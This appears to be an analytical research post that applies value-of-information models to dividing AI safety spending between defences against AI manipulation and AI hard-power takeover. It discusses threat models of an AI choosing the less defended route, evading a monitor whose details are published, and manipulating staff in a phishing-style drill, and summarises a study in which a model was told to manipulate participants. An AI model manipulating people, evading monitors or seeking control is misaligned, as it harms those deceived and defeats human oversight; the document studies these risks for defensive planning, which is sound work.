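Farmers who spread lime on acidic soil have a similar margin for error. In a Western Australian example from David Pannell's *88* (Pannell Discussions, 2006), profit peaks at 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any amount from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earns within 5% of the maximum. Pannell, an agricultural economist, would rather know the location and width of this flat range than the exact peak.

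In the two-route model too, a wide range of splits does almost as well as the best one. Suppose the undefended hard-power risk, b, is 10 percentage points (all the numbers for the model are illustrative). If the undefended manipulation risk, a, is 5 points, any manipulation share from 18% to 59% prevents at least 95% as much risk as the best split. If a is 15 points, the same is true from 37% to 76%. Without measuring anything, a planner can pick any share from 37% to 59% and be within 5% of the best result in both cases.

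### What perfect information is worth

The square law leads to a rule of thumb for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI ≈ ½ × curvature × variance of the best split

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the risk changes as the share moves, and the variance measures how far the best share might lie from its average. *Proximal Decision Analysis* uses this kind of approximation to estimate the value of perfect information from the original probabilities and from tests of how sensitive the outcome is to each quantity.

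If a is equally likely to be 5 or 15 points, the planner should act on the average of 10 and split effort evenly, which leaves an average risk of 4.46 points. A planner who knew a would put 38% of effort into manipulation if it were 5 and 57% if it were 15, leaving risks of 3.16 and 5.47 points, an average of 4.31. Knowing a would therefore reduce average risk by 0.15 points, which is the EVPI. The rule of thumb gives about 0.17, using a curvature of 40 and a variance of 0.0084 (with shares as fractions).

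Perfect knowledge of manipulability moves the best split by 18 percentage points and lowers the average risk by 0.15 points, to 4.31 points. An even split of a 2.3% larger budget would lower the risk by the same amount, so the knowledge is worth no more to this planner than 2.3% more money.

Greater uncertainty makes knowledge more valuable. If a is equally likely to be 1 or 19 points, its average is still 10 and the planner should still choose an even split. But the best shares are now 12% and 61%, EVPI is 0.68 points, and perfect information is worth 11% more budget. So someone who thinks people might be either almost impossible or very easy to manipulate has a much better reason to want a study than someone who only doubts the exact figure.

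The best choice is often barely better than its neighbours, as it is here. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) write in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that such flat optima had been "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They were worried about experiments that pay volunteers for accurate answers, because a volunteer could respond quite differently from the ideal and lose hardly any money. They expected the same flatness wherever a choice depends on a point along a continuous scale.

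*Flat Earth Economics* (Pannell, 2006) argues that information used to refine a decision is often worth little, because even large departures from the optimum make little difference to the payoff. *An Expected Value of Sample Information (EVSI) Approach for Estimating the Payoff* (Queiroz, Perrin and colleagues, 2023) used field experiments on ten farms to calculate the gain from adjusting nitrogen fertiliser to the soil in each part of a field, which was about $1.81 an acre. But *The Value of Information in Herbicide Decision Making for Weed Control* (Pannell, 1994) found that information about weather and weeds could be worth up to 15% of a wheat crop's expected gross margin. Payoffs are commonly insensitive to departures from the optimum, but an analyst has to check this for each decision.

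One reason it can fail is that the planner may be unable to divide the money. Suppose the whole budget must go to one of the two defences, perhaps because each needs a large team to work at all. When *a* is either 5 or 15 points, EVPI is 2.4 points, about 16 times its value when the planner can choose any split. The two-programme example had this all-or-nothing form, which is why knowing manipulability could be worth half a point there even though the programmes cut the risk by only 1 to 3 points.

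### The effect of a larger budget

The value of knowing manipulability also depends on k, which doubles when the budget doubles. If b is 10 points and a is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the figures are as follows.

| k | Average risk left by an even split | EVPI | Extra budget worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 0.21 points | 23% |
| 0.5 | 15.6 points | 0.51 points | 13% |
| 1 | 12.1 points | 0.41 points | 7% |
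| 3 | 4.5 points | 0.15 points | 2.3% |
| 6 | 1.0 point | 0.03 points | 1.2% |

EVPI in points is highest for a medium-sized budget, when k is about 0.5 and spending the whole budget on one route could cut that route's risk by about 40%. It is lower for a very small budget, which prevents little risk however the planner divides it, and for a very large one, which leaves little risk on either route for a better split to remove.

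The value of perfect information, measured in money, falls steadily as k rises. When k is small, a planner should put all or nearly all of the budget into the larger of the two risks, so not knowing which is larger wastes much of it. This supports the research-first view if AI safety work can achieve little with present methods and money. When k is 0.5, a planner could give up about an eighth of the budget to learn the truth for certain and do no worse.

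A high k can come from better defences as well as from more money, so research funds could also go towards improving defences. Pannell Discussions' *43* contrasts research that helps farmers choose the right amount of an input with research that produces a better crop variety. A better variety raises the whole curve, while information about inputs only moves the farmer along it, and the curve is nearly flat at the top. In the two-route model with k at 3, making both defences 10% more effective would cut the average risk by 0.62 points, four times as much as perfect knowledge of manipulability would. Research on defences isn't necessarily the better use of money, though, because a 10% improvement might cost far more than an experiment on persuasion.

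### When the attacker takes the easier route

The two-route model adds the two risks together, as if an AI system would use each route equally readily whatever defences it met. A capable AI might instead find out which route is easier and take it. The planner then faces only the larger of the two risks:

risk = max[a·exp(−kx), b·exp(−k(1 − x))]

x is still the share that goes to manipulation defences, but a and b are now the chances of catastrophe if the AI tries each route with no defences in place. The best shares are still 38% and 57% if the planner knows a, but an even split is no longer best if the planner doesn't.

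| Manipulation share | Risk if a = 5 | Risk if a = 15 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.58 points | 4.73 points | 3.16 points |
| 50% | 2.23 points | 3.35 points | 2.79 points |
| 57% | 2.73 points | 2.73 points | 2.73 points |
| best share for each a | 1.58 points | 2.73 points | 2.16 points |

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is now about 0.6 points, which is equivalent to increasing the budget by about 16% instead of 2.3%. If *a* could be 1 or 19 points, it would be equivalent to a 32% increase.

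A wrong split raises the risk more here than in the original model. When the planner puts too much into manipulation defences, hard power becomes easier and manipulation becomes harder. In the original model, the fall in manipulation risk offsets most of the rise in hard-power risk. But an AI that takes the easier route avoids the stronger defence, so the extra protection prevents nothing. With k at 3, an error of 10 percentage points raises the risk by up to 35%, compared with 5% in the original model.

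The planner in the table should prepare for high manipulability from the start. Confirming it would not change the split, so measuring is valuable only because the planner might find that people are harder to manipulate, which would free money for hard-power defences. This holds whenever the planner thinks high manipulability is at least 50% likely. If its probability is 25% or less, the planner should prepare for low manipulability, and only finding that people are easy to manipulate would change the split.

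It is unclear how much an AI would know about the defences. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) distinguishes network intruders who learn the defender's latest moves exactly, who have only probabilistic beliefs about them, or who learn nothing useful. An AI could read companies' published safety frameworks, but it might not know which conversations a monitor scans. If it sees the defences half the time and otherwise picks a route at random, perfect information is worth as much to the defender as about 10% more budget. If it always picks at random, the figure is again 2.3%.

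### Pushing attacks elsewhere

Research on terrorism has long assumed that attackers respond to defences. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides resources between targets without knowing which the attacker values most. The attacker observes the defences and then strikes where the expected payoff is highest. The targets can be places or kinds of attack, such as nuclear and biological attacks on the same city.

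In Bier's model, the defender should sometimes leave a target undefended, especially when money is short and the targets differ greatly in value. This gives some support to planners who would spend nothing on manipulation defences, although the condition for spending nothing in the two-route model stays the same.

Defending one target too well can also increase expected harm, because it pushes the attacker towards other targets that may matter more to the defender. Suppose, for illustration, that manipulation would succeed 30% of the time and leave people alive under an AI's control, which counts as 1 unit of harm, while hard power would succeed 20% of the time and be five times as harmful. An AI that cared only about success would choose manipulation, for an expected harm of 0.3 units. A defence that cut manipulation's success rate to 10% would make the AI switch to hard power, raising the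 expected harm to 1 unit. The planner would do better not to add the defence against manipulation unless there was also money to strengthen defences against hard power.

The two-route model treats every catastrophe as equally bad, so in that model a wrong split cannot be worse than leaving the money unspent. If some catastrophes are worse than others, it can be, and the optimum is not flat at the point where the AI switches routes. Before funding strong manipulation defences, a planner would then want to know what the AI would do once they were in place. Measuring manipulability would answer only part of that question.

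Bier makes the related point that good intelligence about attackers is valuable when there are too many targets to protect one by one. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), the published version of the model, also finds that the defender prefers to make its defences public, because showing the attacker where they are strong can influence where the attack comes. It is less clear that an AI company should publicise its defences, since a detailed description of a monitor could help an AI evade it.

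### Knowing how the attacker chooses

An attacker's willingness to switch targets can matter more than which target it prefers. Nikoofal and Gümüs calculate the value of knowing each in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*. Their strategic attacker ranks targets as the government does and chooses the one with the best payoff after seeing the defences. Their nonstrategic attacker always attacks the same target but adjusts its effort to the defences.

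Against a strategic attacker, the government should spread its budget over the most valuable targets until the expected damage is the same at each. If the attacker is nonstrategic, the government should instead concentrate its budget on the target that the attacker prefers. The wrong plan wastes a lot of money, so knowing whether the attacker is strategic is generally worth more than knowing which target a nonstrategic attacker prefers.

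That ranking comes from a numerical study with two targets. The attacker was equally likely to be strategic or nonstrategic, and a nonstrategic attacker was equally likely to prefer either target. The advantage shrinks when the targets differ a lot in value, and it can disappear when the attacker is probably nonstrategic and prefers the less valuable one. Nikoofal and Gümüs's evidence that real attackers can be nonstrategic is also thin. They point out that New York and Boston, where the September 11 attacks took place or began, were among the top recipients of federal security grants between 2000 and 2008. Most of that period came after the attacks, so the grants may have been a response to them.

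The two-route model gives a similar ranking if some AI systems would use hard power regardless of the defences, perhaps because their developers trained them mainly to find software flaws. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be of this kind or to take the easier route, and that b is 10 points, a is 5 or 15, and k is 3. Without further information, the planner should give manipulation defences 38% of the budget, which leaves an average risk of 2.37 points. Learning which kind of AI it is would lower that risk by 0.75 points, compared with 0.21 for learning how manipulable people are.

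The ranking reverses if the alternative is an AI that picks one of the two routes at random. Learning a is then worth 0.34 points, while learning the kind of AI on its own is worth only about 0.01. Once the planner knows a, the best split is the same for both kinds of AI. Research on how AI systems choose between routes could therefore be more useful for setting the split than research on people, but only if some systems strongly favour one route.

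In Nikoofal and Gümüs's model, as in the two-route model, the value of information generally rises with the budget at first and then falls. In most cases it reaches zero once the government can afford to protect every target that matters. For example, if two targets are worth 0.8 and 0.2, a government with a budget above 1 gains nothing from knowing which one a nonstrategic attacker prefers. If a government expects a nonstrategic attacker but faces a strategic one, however, the value of knowing this levels off in their formulas instead of falling to zero.

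In the two-route model, EVPI shrinks as the budget grows but never reaches zero, because no defence is perfect. It can reach zero if an AI gives up when its chances are poor. With a manipulation share of 57% and k at 3, the easier route succeeds no more than 2.73% of the time, whether a is 5 or 15 points. An AI that acts only when its chance of success is above 3% would not try, and the planner could ignore manipulability. This depends on the AI having something to lose from a failed attempt and on the defences staying strong while it waits.

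### Choosing carefully before measuring

Planners may gain more by thinking about the split than by studying people. Keisler's *Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis* (2004) simulated organisations choosing which projects to fund. They could rank the projects by expected value per dollar using rough estimates, or pay for better estimates first. Ranking projects with rough estimates, instead of funding them at random, often improved results more than refining the estimates did afterwards.

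In the two-route model, a planner who picked a split at random, with every share equally likely, would face an average risk of 6.33 points. Choosing an even split based on existing beliefs lowers the risk to 4.46, and knowing the value of a lowers it further to 4.31. Using existing beliefs therefore reduces risk about twelve times as much as adding perfect information does, or about four times as much if the AI takes the easier route.

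Random funding is a very weak baseline, and a planner who already divides effort sensibly can make only the smaller gain. But the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not give the companies' present split, so it could be poor. If manipulation defences now got 10% of the budget in the example, the average risk would be 8.1 points. Moving to an even split would lower it by 3.6 points without any new research.

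*Components of Portfolio Value of Information* (Zan and Bickel, 2013) separates the gain from ranking projects better from the gain from being able to leave projects out, and identifies conditions in which most of the value comes from ranking. For AI safety, leaving a project out could mean spending nothing on manipulation defences. If a planner is sure that both defences deserve some money, a study can only improve how the money is divided between them.

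Simple ranking can work poorly when projects affect each other's value. Keisler's projects did not, as Durbach, Algorta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and frugal heuristics for portfolio decisions with positive project interactions*. When they simulated projects that were worth more together, rules that ignored these links risked producing poor portfolios, while two fairly simple rules that took account of them often came close to the best result. Defences against manipulation and against hard power do affect each other's value, so before ranking them a planner should at least ask whether an AI would need both routes or only one.

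### Low compared with what?

A small percentage of a large budget can pay for a lot of research. If a programme has $100 million to divide, 2.3% is $2.3 million. An experiment on manipulation with 2,000 participants at $25 each and $150,000 for staff and computing would cost $200,000, so $2.3 million would pay for eleven. If the AI takes the easier route, perfect information is worth about $16 million, or 80 such experiments.

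A real experiment would be worth less than these sums but could still be worth its cost. Pannell Discussions' *24* makes the same comparison for a farmer deciding whether to pay for a soil test. The benefit is small because the optimum is flat, but the test may be cheap.

A planner with $100 million to divide could reasonably pay $200,000 for an experiment that provided a tenth of the value of perfect information, since that tenth would be worth $230,000. If the planner had only $2 million to divide, even perfect information would be worth just $46,000, and the planner should spend the $200,000 on defences instead.

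## Whether a feasible study could change the split

Perfect information can be valuable even when every feasible study is worthless. In the two-programme example, a planner who puts the chance of high manipulability at 20% funds the hard-power programme, and would switch to the other programme if that estimate rose to 50%. Finding out for certain whether manipulability is high would be worth 0.2 points of risk to this planner, but a real test can be wrong.

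### Tests too weak to matter

Suppose a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether or not people are highly manipulable (the numbers in these examples are illustrative). The probability of a result indicating high manipulability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38%. That result raises the planner's belief in high manipulability from 20% to 0.14/0.38, or about 37%. The opposite result lowers it to about 10%. The planner funds hard power in both cases, so the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is zero.

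If the test is right with probability r, a report of high manipulability takes the belief past 50% only if 0.2r is greater than 0.8(1 − r). The test therefore has to be more than 80% accurate. Above that level, the planner gains 1 point by switching when the report is right and loses 1 point when it is wrong, so

EVSI = 0.2r − 0.8(1 − r) = r − 0.8

A 90% accurate test is worth 0.10 points, half as much as perfect information. For a planner whose belief is 50%, the 70% test would be worth 0.2 points, because any result would break the tie.

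Repeating a weak test can help. The planner at 20% could run several 70% tests and switch if enough of them report high manipulability.

| Number of 70% tests | Value of all of them together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.026 points |
| 3 | 0.047 points |
| 5 | 0.081 points |
| 10 | 0.132 points |

The second test adds more than the first, but these figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If all ten use the same kind of volunteer and are wrong for the same reason, together they are worth nothing, because a single test is worth nothing.

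### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, the first small amount of information has no value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain why. With almost no information, the decision maker takes nearly the same act, a₀, whatever the result. More information makes some results z likelier in some states s, but the probabilities q(z given s) still have to add up to one in each state, so their rates of change q′ add up to zero:

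V′(0) = sum over s of P(s)·U(a₀,s)·[sum over z of q′(z given s)] = 0

Here V′(0) is the gain per unit from the first small amount of information, P(s) is the probability of state s, and U(a₀,s) is how good the act a₀ is in that state. The proof requires that, as information increases from zero, the probabilities of the results change smoothly and the best act changes continuously.

If the first unit of information is worthless and a large amount is not, some later units must be worth more than earlier ones. People will then buy a lot of information or none. Chade and Schlee show that the theorem needs strong conditions and can fail, for instance when two acts are tied. They still think this pattern of increasing value is hard to rule out in general, and give a simple example in which the value of a study keeps rising faster as the sample grows.

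In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) call a decision maker confident if small changes in belief would leave the best act the same, undecided if two acts are tied, and flexible if the best act shifts smoothly with belief. Their "confidence set" contains the beliefs at which every act that is best today would still be best. Information has value only if it might move the belief outside this set. For the planner at 20%, the set runs from 0 to 50%.

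How the evidence arrives also matters. De Lara and Gossner calculate the value per unit of a very small amount of information, θ, for several kinds of evidence. In the last five rows of the table, two equally likely results move the belief up or down by θ to the power α, so a smaller α means larger moves.

| Kind of evidence | Confident | Undecided | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous noisy signal | zero | infinite | positive |
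| Rare events that are likelier in one state | zero or positive | positive | positive |
| Two results, α below 1/2 | zero | infinite | infinite |
| Two results, α = 1/2 | zero | infinite | positive |
| Two results, α between 1/2 and 1 | zero | infinite | zero |
| Two results, α = 1 | zero | positive | zero |
| Two results, α above 1 | zero | zero | zero |

"Infinite" means that the value per unit grows without limit as the amount shrinks, though the total value stays below that of perfect information. Rare events are the only evidence in the table that can help a confident decision maker, and only if a single event would reverse the choice.

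### Where an adjustable split falls

A planner who can divide the budget in any proportion is usually flexible, so almost any informative study has some value. But De Lara and Gossner prove that this value is roughly proportional to the square of how far the study moves the planner's belief, which means a weak study is worth very little.

Tests have little value in the two-route model. The table below gives the value of tests of different accuracy when b is 10 points, k is 3 and a is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The last column gives their value in dollars to a planner with $100 million to divide.

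| Accuracy | EVSI | Equivalent extra budget |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.006 points | $84,000 |
| 70% | 0.023 points | $340,000 |
| 80% | 0.052 points | $780,000 |
| 90% | 0.094 points | $1.4 million |
| 100% | 0.152 points | $2.3 million |

The $200,000 experiment costed earlier would be worth running if it were 70% accurate but not if it were 60% accurate.

The same planner can be flexible over one range of beliefs and confident over another. In De Lara and Gossner's main example, someone decides how much insurance to buy from a company that charges a fixed fee. When the chance of a loss is low, they buy none, and slightly worse news doesn't change that. Above a certain chance, the best amount of cover rises smoothly with the risk. Similarly, in the two-route model with k at 1, manipulation defences should get nothing until the expected manipulation risk passes 3.7 points. A study that could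 only raise it from 2 points to 3 would have no value, even though the planner can adjust the split as finely as they like.

### Rare but decisive results

Whether the first unit of information is worthless depends on what researchers do with it. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures the amount of information by how far results move beliefs on average. Whitmeyer assumes that the decision maker gets the most useful results possible for each amount. The first unit then always has positive value if at least two options are worth considering, and later units are never worth more than earlier ones. If the decision maker instead gets the least useful results possible and has a finite number of options, the first unit is almost always worthless.

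This favours studies that will probably find nothing but would settle the matter if they found something. For example, a test might never report high manipulability by mistake, but detect it only 16% of the time when it is there. By the standard measure of information, the average fall in entropy, this test is about as informative as the 70% test. The planner at 20% would get a positive result only 3% of the time, but that result would justify switching, so the test is worth 0.03 points while the 70% test is worth nothing.

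The test loses its value if it produces too many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, a positive result would bring the belief only to 50%. Researchers also cannot freely choose which results are possible. Whitmeyer's proof shows what a well-chosen study could do, but it does not guarantee that anyone can design one for manipulability.

### A study of 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, may be the largest study so far designed to measure manipulation by an AI rather than persuasion in general. It reports nine experiments with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, covering public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. The 10,101 participants came from websites where people do small tasks for pay.

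Participants first rated their views from 0 to 100, for example how far they supported a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the AI, which argued for one side without revealing that this was its goal. In one version, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative methods. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Participants then rated their views again and could act on them by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up some of a small bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement.

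The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side changed sides, and how many of all participants committed money. The percentages come from Akbulut and colleagues' counts.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
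| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Beliefs changed more easily than behaviour. On policy, the AI changed many more minds than the cards did, but the difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance. On health, the AI told to manipulate changed more minds without detectably increasing spending. The cards were one-sided, so the comparison measures only how much more persuasive the AI was than biased reading material.

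Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the AI manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works. They looked for eight methods, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and making people doubt those around them. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's messages used at least one of these methods when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions had about the same effect on policy views and on actions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and attacks on other groups with more, but these correlations don't establish cause. Another AI model counted the methods, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

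### Which results could have moved a planner

A planner who thinks there is a 20% chance that people are highly manipulable would need a result more than four times as likely if they are than if they are not to change the split. Akbulut and colleagues' results probably fall well short of that, because even someone who thinks officials are almost impossible to manipulate could expect volunteers to change their minds about an imaginary investment fund. If results like these had an 80% chance of appearing if people are highly manipulable and a 60% chance if they are not, they would raise the planner's estimate from 20% to 25%.

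A planner who is 60% confident that people are highly manipulable, and already funds the manipulation programme, could have learned more. Suppose the study had a 5% chance of finding no effect if people are highly manipulable and a 30% chance if they are not. Finding no effect would have lowered this planner's confidence to 20%, and the planner would have moved the money to hard power. The chance of that result makes the study worth 0.09 points in advance.

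Manipulative methods seem to have made little difference to how effective the AI was on policy. If the version that used them had been far more effective than the other, that would have been the most relevant finding for manipulation defences, because a monitor that detected those methods would have looked like a better investment.

An earlier experiment informed a company's decision to release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative methods more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The results "did not near alert thresholds", and the company judged the model acceptable to release. The section on manipulation gives no figure for the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the decision.

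Google DeepMind tested a model's hacking ability in two stages. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which was enough to trigger an alert. It then completed none of 13 more realistic ones, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. A weak test can be useful as a first stage. If the planner at 20% runs the 70% test first and runs a 90% test only after a positive result, the two tests together are worth 0.102 points. This is slightly more than the 90% test alone, and the planner runs the expensive test only 38% of the time.

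### From volunteers to office-holders

A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't make volunteers more like ministers or data-centre engineers. Suppose a study measures volunteers perfectly. If the people who matter are like the volunteers, its result is also right for them, and if not, it is no better than a coin toss. The planner at 20% therefore needs to be more than 60% sure that the two groups are alike for a study of any size to have value.

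Akbulut and colleagues found that people responded differently in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. If volunteers' responses in one country poorly predict those of volunteers in another, they may predict office-holders' responses even less well.

Researchers cannot easily close this gap, because they should not do participants real harm. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes small for this reason. An experiment that tried to make an official betray a colleague would be more informative, but no ethics board should allow it without safeguards that would also make it less realistic.

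Conversations in the study could end after five exchanges, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. An AI adviser could build trust over years, but an official would also have time to catch mistakes and ask other people. The experiments used only text and did not cover companionship or romance. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that Google DeepMind plans to test audio, video and AI agents, and is exploring how to study deeply held beliefs ethically.

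Findings about one model may not hold for the next. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models almost always refused to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Developers can quickly change how readily a model manipulates people by training it differently. How effectively models manipulate may change more slowly, since Google DeepMind found no significant difference between two generations, although an experiment with 610 people could have missed a modest one.

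### Results that arrive late

A planner who must pick one programme and cannot switch later gains nothing from a study that reports after the choice. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) models an investor who must decide when to act. In the model, the value of knowing the truth rises with the current level of profit, peaks, and falls to zero once profits are so high that the investor would act at once regardless. Planners who feared an imminent takeover could be in a similar position if they would fund the same emergency measures whatever a study found.

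Lateness matters much less if the planner can still direct the remaining money. In the two-route model, with a at either 5 or 15 points, the best manipulation shares are 38% and 57%. A planner who spends evenly on both defences while waiting can still reach either share after committing up to 77% of the budget. Even with 90% committed, perfect information keeps about three-quarters of its value, because small errors in the split do little harm. These results assume that money spent late buys as much protection as money spent early. If defences take years to build, late spending may not help.

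### When a lower bound is enough

Some people doubt that anyone can measure the kind of persuasion that would matter most. There is no agreed point at which persuasion becomes superhuman, and difficulty depends on the request. Keeping someone scrolling for another minute is much easier than getting them to commit a crime they have already decided against. It is also unclear whether bribery counts as persuasion when an AI pays with its own earnings. Developers could train models to do well on any fixed test, and researchers may be unable to design a test for methods that no human has thought of.

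These are good reasons to think no experiment will find the upper limit of what AI can do to people, but a planner may not need it. In the version of the two-programme example that scores manipulability from 0 to 1, the manipulation programme is better if the score is above 0.5. A study showing that the score is at least 0.6 would settle the choice, even if nobody knew whether the true score was 0.7 or 1.

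A lower bound on human manipulability can give a planner reason to fund manipulation defences, but it cannot show that they are unnecessary, because a better AI or a longer campaign could succeed where the tested attempt failed.

In the earlier example of an AI that can approach 200 people without being exposed, a lower bound of 2% on each person's chance of giving in is enough. A company could test for this with a drill in a data centre, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails. An AI would try to get 100 workers to open an outside connection that was secretly harmless.

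If the true rate of giving in were 2% or less, the chance that six or more of the 100 workers gave in would be below 2%. If the rate were 10%, that chance would be 94%. The planner would learn more about the split from this drill than from an opinion experiment a hundred times its size, because the drill tests the right people on the action that matters. The lower bound it sets on the rate should still hold for more capable models, unless staff become more careful. If only one worker gave in, the planner would learn much less, because a later model might spend three weeks befriending the other 99 and persuade more of them.

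## What the finding could be worth outside this decision

A study of manipulability that doesn't change how safety effort is divided may still help a regulator write election rules, or help the same planner decide how much to spend in total. De Lara (2026) proves in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision whose payoff is added to the total.

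The proof starts from V(p), the average payoff of the best option when the planner's belief is p. Then

value of information = E[V(belief afterwards)] − V(belief now)

Each option's average payoff is a straight line in p, and V is the upper edge of these lines, so V is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. Any information is at least as valuable in one problem as in another exactly when the first problem's V minus the second's is also convex. A convex function of this kind is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so this difference is the V of some third decision, which is the one to add.

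Even if learning about manipulability is worth nothing for the split, it keeps its full value for a separate decision, as long as neither choice affects the payoff of the other. A rule about political chatbots nearly meets this condition. Choosing a better manipulation defence does not, because it changes how much each dollar of the split achieves, so a planner has to make those two decisions together.

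### New options can make an answer matter less

Adding an option to an existing decision, unlike adding a separate decision, can make information less valuable. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first the doctor can only do nothing or apply a cast. Surgery would be worthwhile only if the doctor were confident that the bone was out of place, so it replaces the cast in those cases and doesn't affect the choice between a cast and nothing. Allowing surgery therefore never makes information less valuable. Rehabilitation exercises, however, would be a compromise for doubtful cases, and a doctor who can prescribe them no longer gains from a test that only slightly changes the odds.

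Whitmeyer calls an option like surgery "refining" because it becomes the best choice at beliefs where only one of the existing options was best. Adding a single option that is best at some beliefs makes information more valuable, whatever the starting belief, only if that option is refining.

The two-programme example can show both effects. The manipulation programme cuts the risk by 3 points if people are highly manipulable and 1 point if not, and the hard-power programme cuts it by 2 points either way. Suppose, for illustration, that there is also a mixed programme, which would cut the risk by 2.6 points if people are highly manipulable and 1.7 if not, and an emergency programme, which would cut it by 3.25 points or nothing. The planner thinks there is a 50% chance that people are highly manipulable.

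| Options | Value of a study that moves the belief to 40% or 60% | Expected value of perfect information (EVPI) |
|---|---|---|
| the two original programmes | 0.10 points | 0.50 points |
| with the mixed programme added | 0 | 0.35 points |
| with the emergency programme added | 0.10 points | 0.63 points |

With the mixed programme, the planner can now cut the risk by 2.15 points on average without any study, which is a disadvantage only for a researcher seeking funding for one.

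Having fewer options almost never makes information more valuable. A foundation whose rules allow it to fund only cybersecurity therefore has less use for a finding about how easily people are manipulated than one that can fund anything.

### How much to spend in total

If catastrophe needs both manipulation and hard power, greater manipulability can multiply the whole risk and leave the best split unchanged. It still affects the best total. Let B be the total budget as a multiple of the present one, A the risk with no defences, k the strength of the defences, and w the number of points of risk that another budget of the present size would have to prevent to be worth its cost. The planner wants to minimise

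A·exp(−kB) + wB

The best budget is ln(kA/w)/k when kA is greater than w. Doubling A then adds ln(2)/k to that budget, whatever w is. If k is 3, the increase is 23% of the present budget.

Suppose A is equally likely to be 10 or 20 points, and the best budget for a planner who doesn't know which is $100 million. These numbers are again illustrative. A planner who knew A would spend $86.5 million or $109.6 million. Knowing A would be worth about $2 million, even though it wouldn't change the split. If A could be 2 or 20 points instead, knowing it would be worth about $18 million.

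*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar curve for a whole economy. Its baseline is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction, and spending could remove half of that risk. Counting only people now alive, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. With Jones's figures, the ln(2)/k rule would predict a gap of 10 percentage points between these two spending levels, but the gap is 7.5 because each extra dollar of safety spending hurts people more when they have less left to consume. The model doesn't include manipulability, but evidence that manipulability raised the risk would raise the best total spending.

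### Rules, approvals and the choice of defence

Persuasion experiments are more useful for decisions about elections and consumer protection than for deciding how to divide AI safety effort, because the volunteers are more like voters and shoppers than like ministers or data-centre engineers. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) mention European proposals to regulate techniques that distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make informed decisions. To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to know which techniques have that effect. The Decoder describes a study of political persuasion in which the most persuasive AI set-up moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, while almost 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. That finding is relevant to a rule about accuracy in political chatbots.

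Akbulut and colleagues tested an AI talking to one person at a time, not people using AI to write material for an influence campaign. A regulator worried about such campaigns would need a different experiment.

A company also has to decide who may approve high-stakes actions that an AI requests. Suppose a manipulative AI would make ten requests a year, each costing $10 million if an employee agreed, and a second office could stop them all for $1 million a year. The office is worth paying for if employees would agree more than 1% of the time. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the company should pay for the office now. EVPI is $450,000 a year, because measuring the rate might show that the company can do without the office.

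A planner choosing between defences against manipulation needs to know how manipulation works more than how strong it is. According to VentureBeat's *The power of persuasion*, researchers at Google DeepMind think past attempts to reduce AI manipulation mostly addressed harmful outcomes without an understanding of how models persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* found that training a model on examples of persuasion about harmless topics made it more likely to persuade people on harmful ones without being asked. Steering the model's internal activity towards a persuasive personality did not reliably have this effect. If the result holds widely, developers should check their training data as well as monitor conversations.

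### Planners who disagree

Suppose one planner in the two-programme example puts the chance of high manipulability at 5% and another puts it at 95%. The first funds hard power, the second funds manipulation defences, and the EVPI is 0.05 points for each. A group that averaged their beliefs would put the chance at 50%, and its EVPI would be ten times as high, at 0.5 points.

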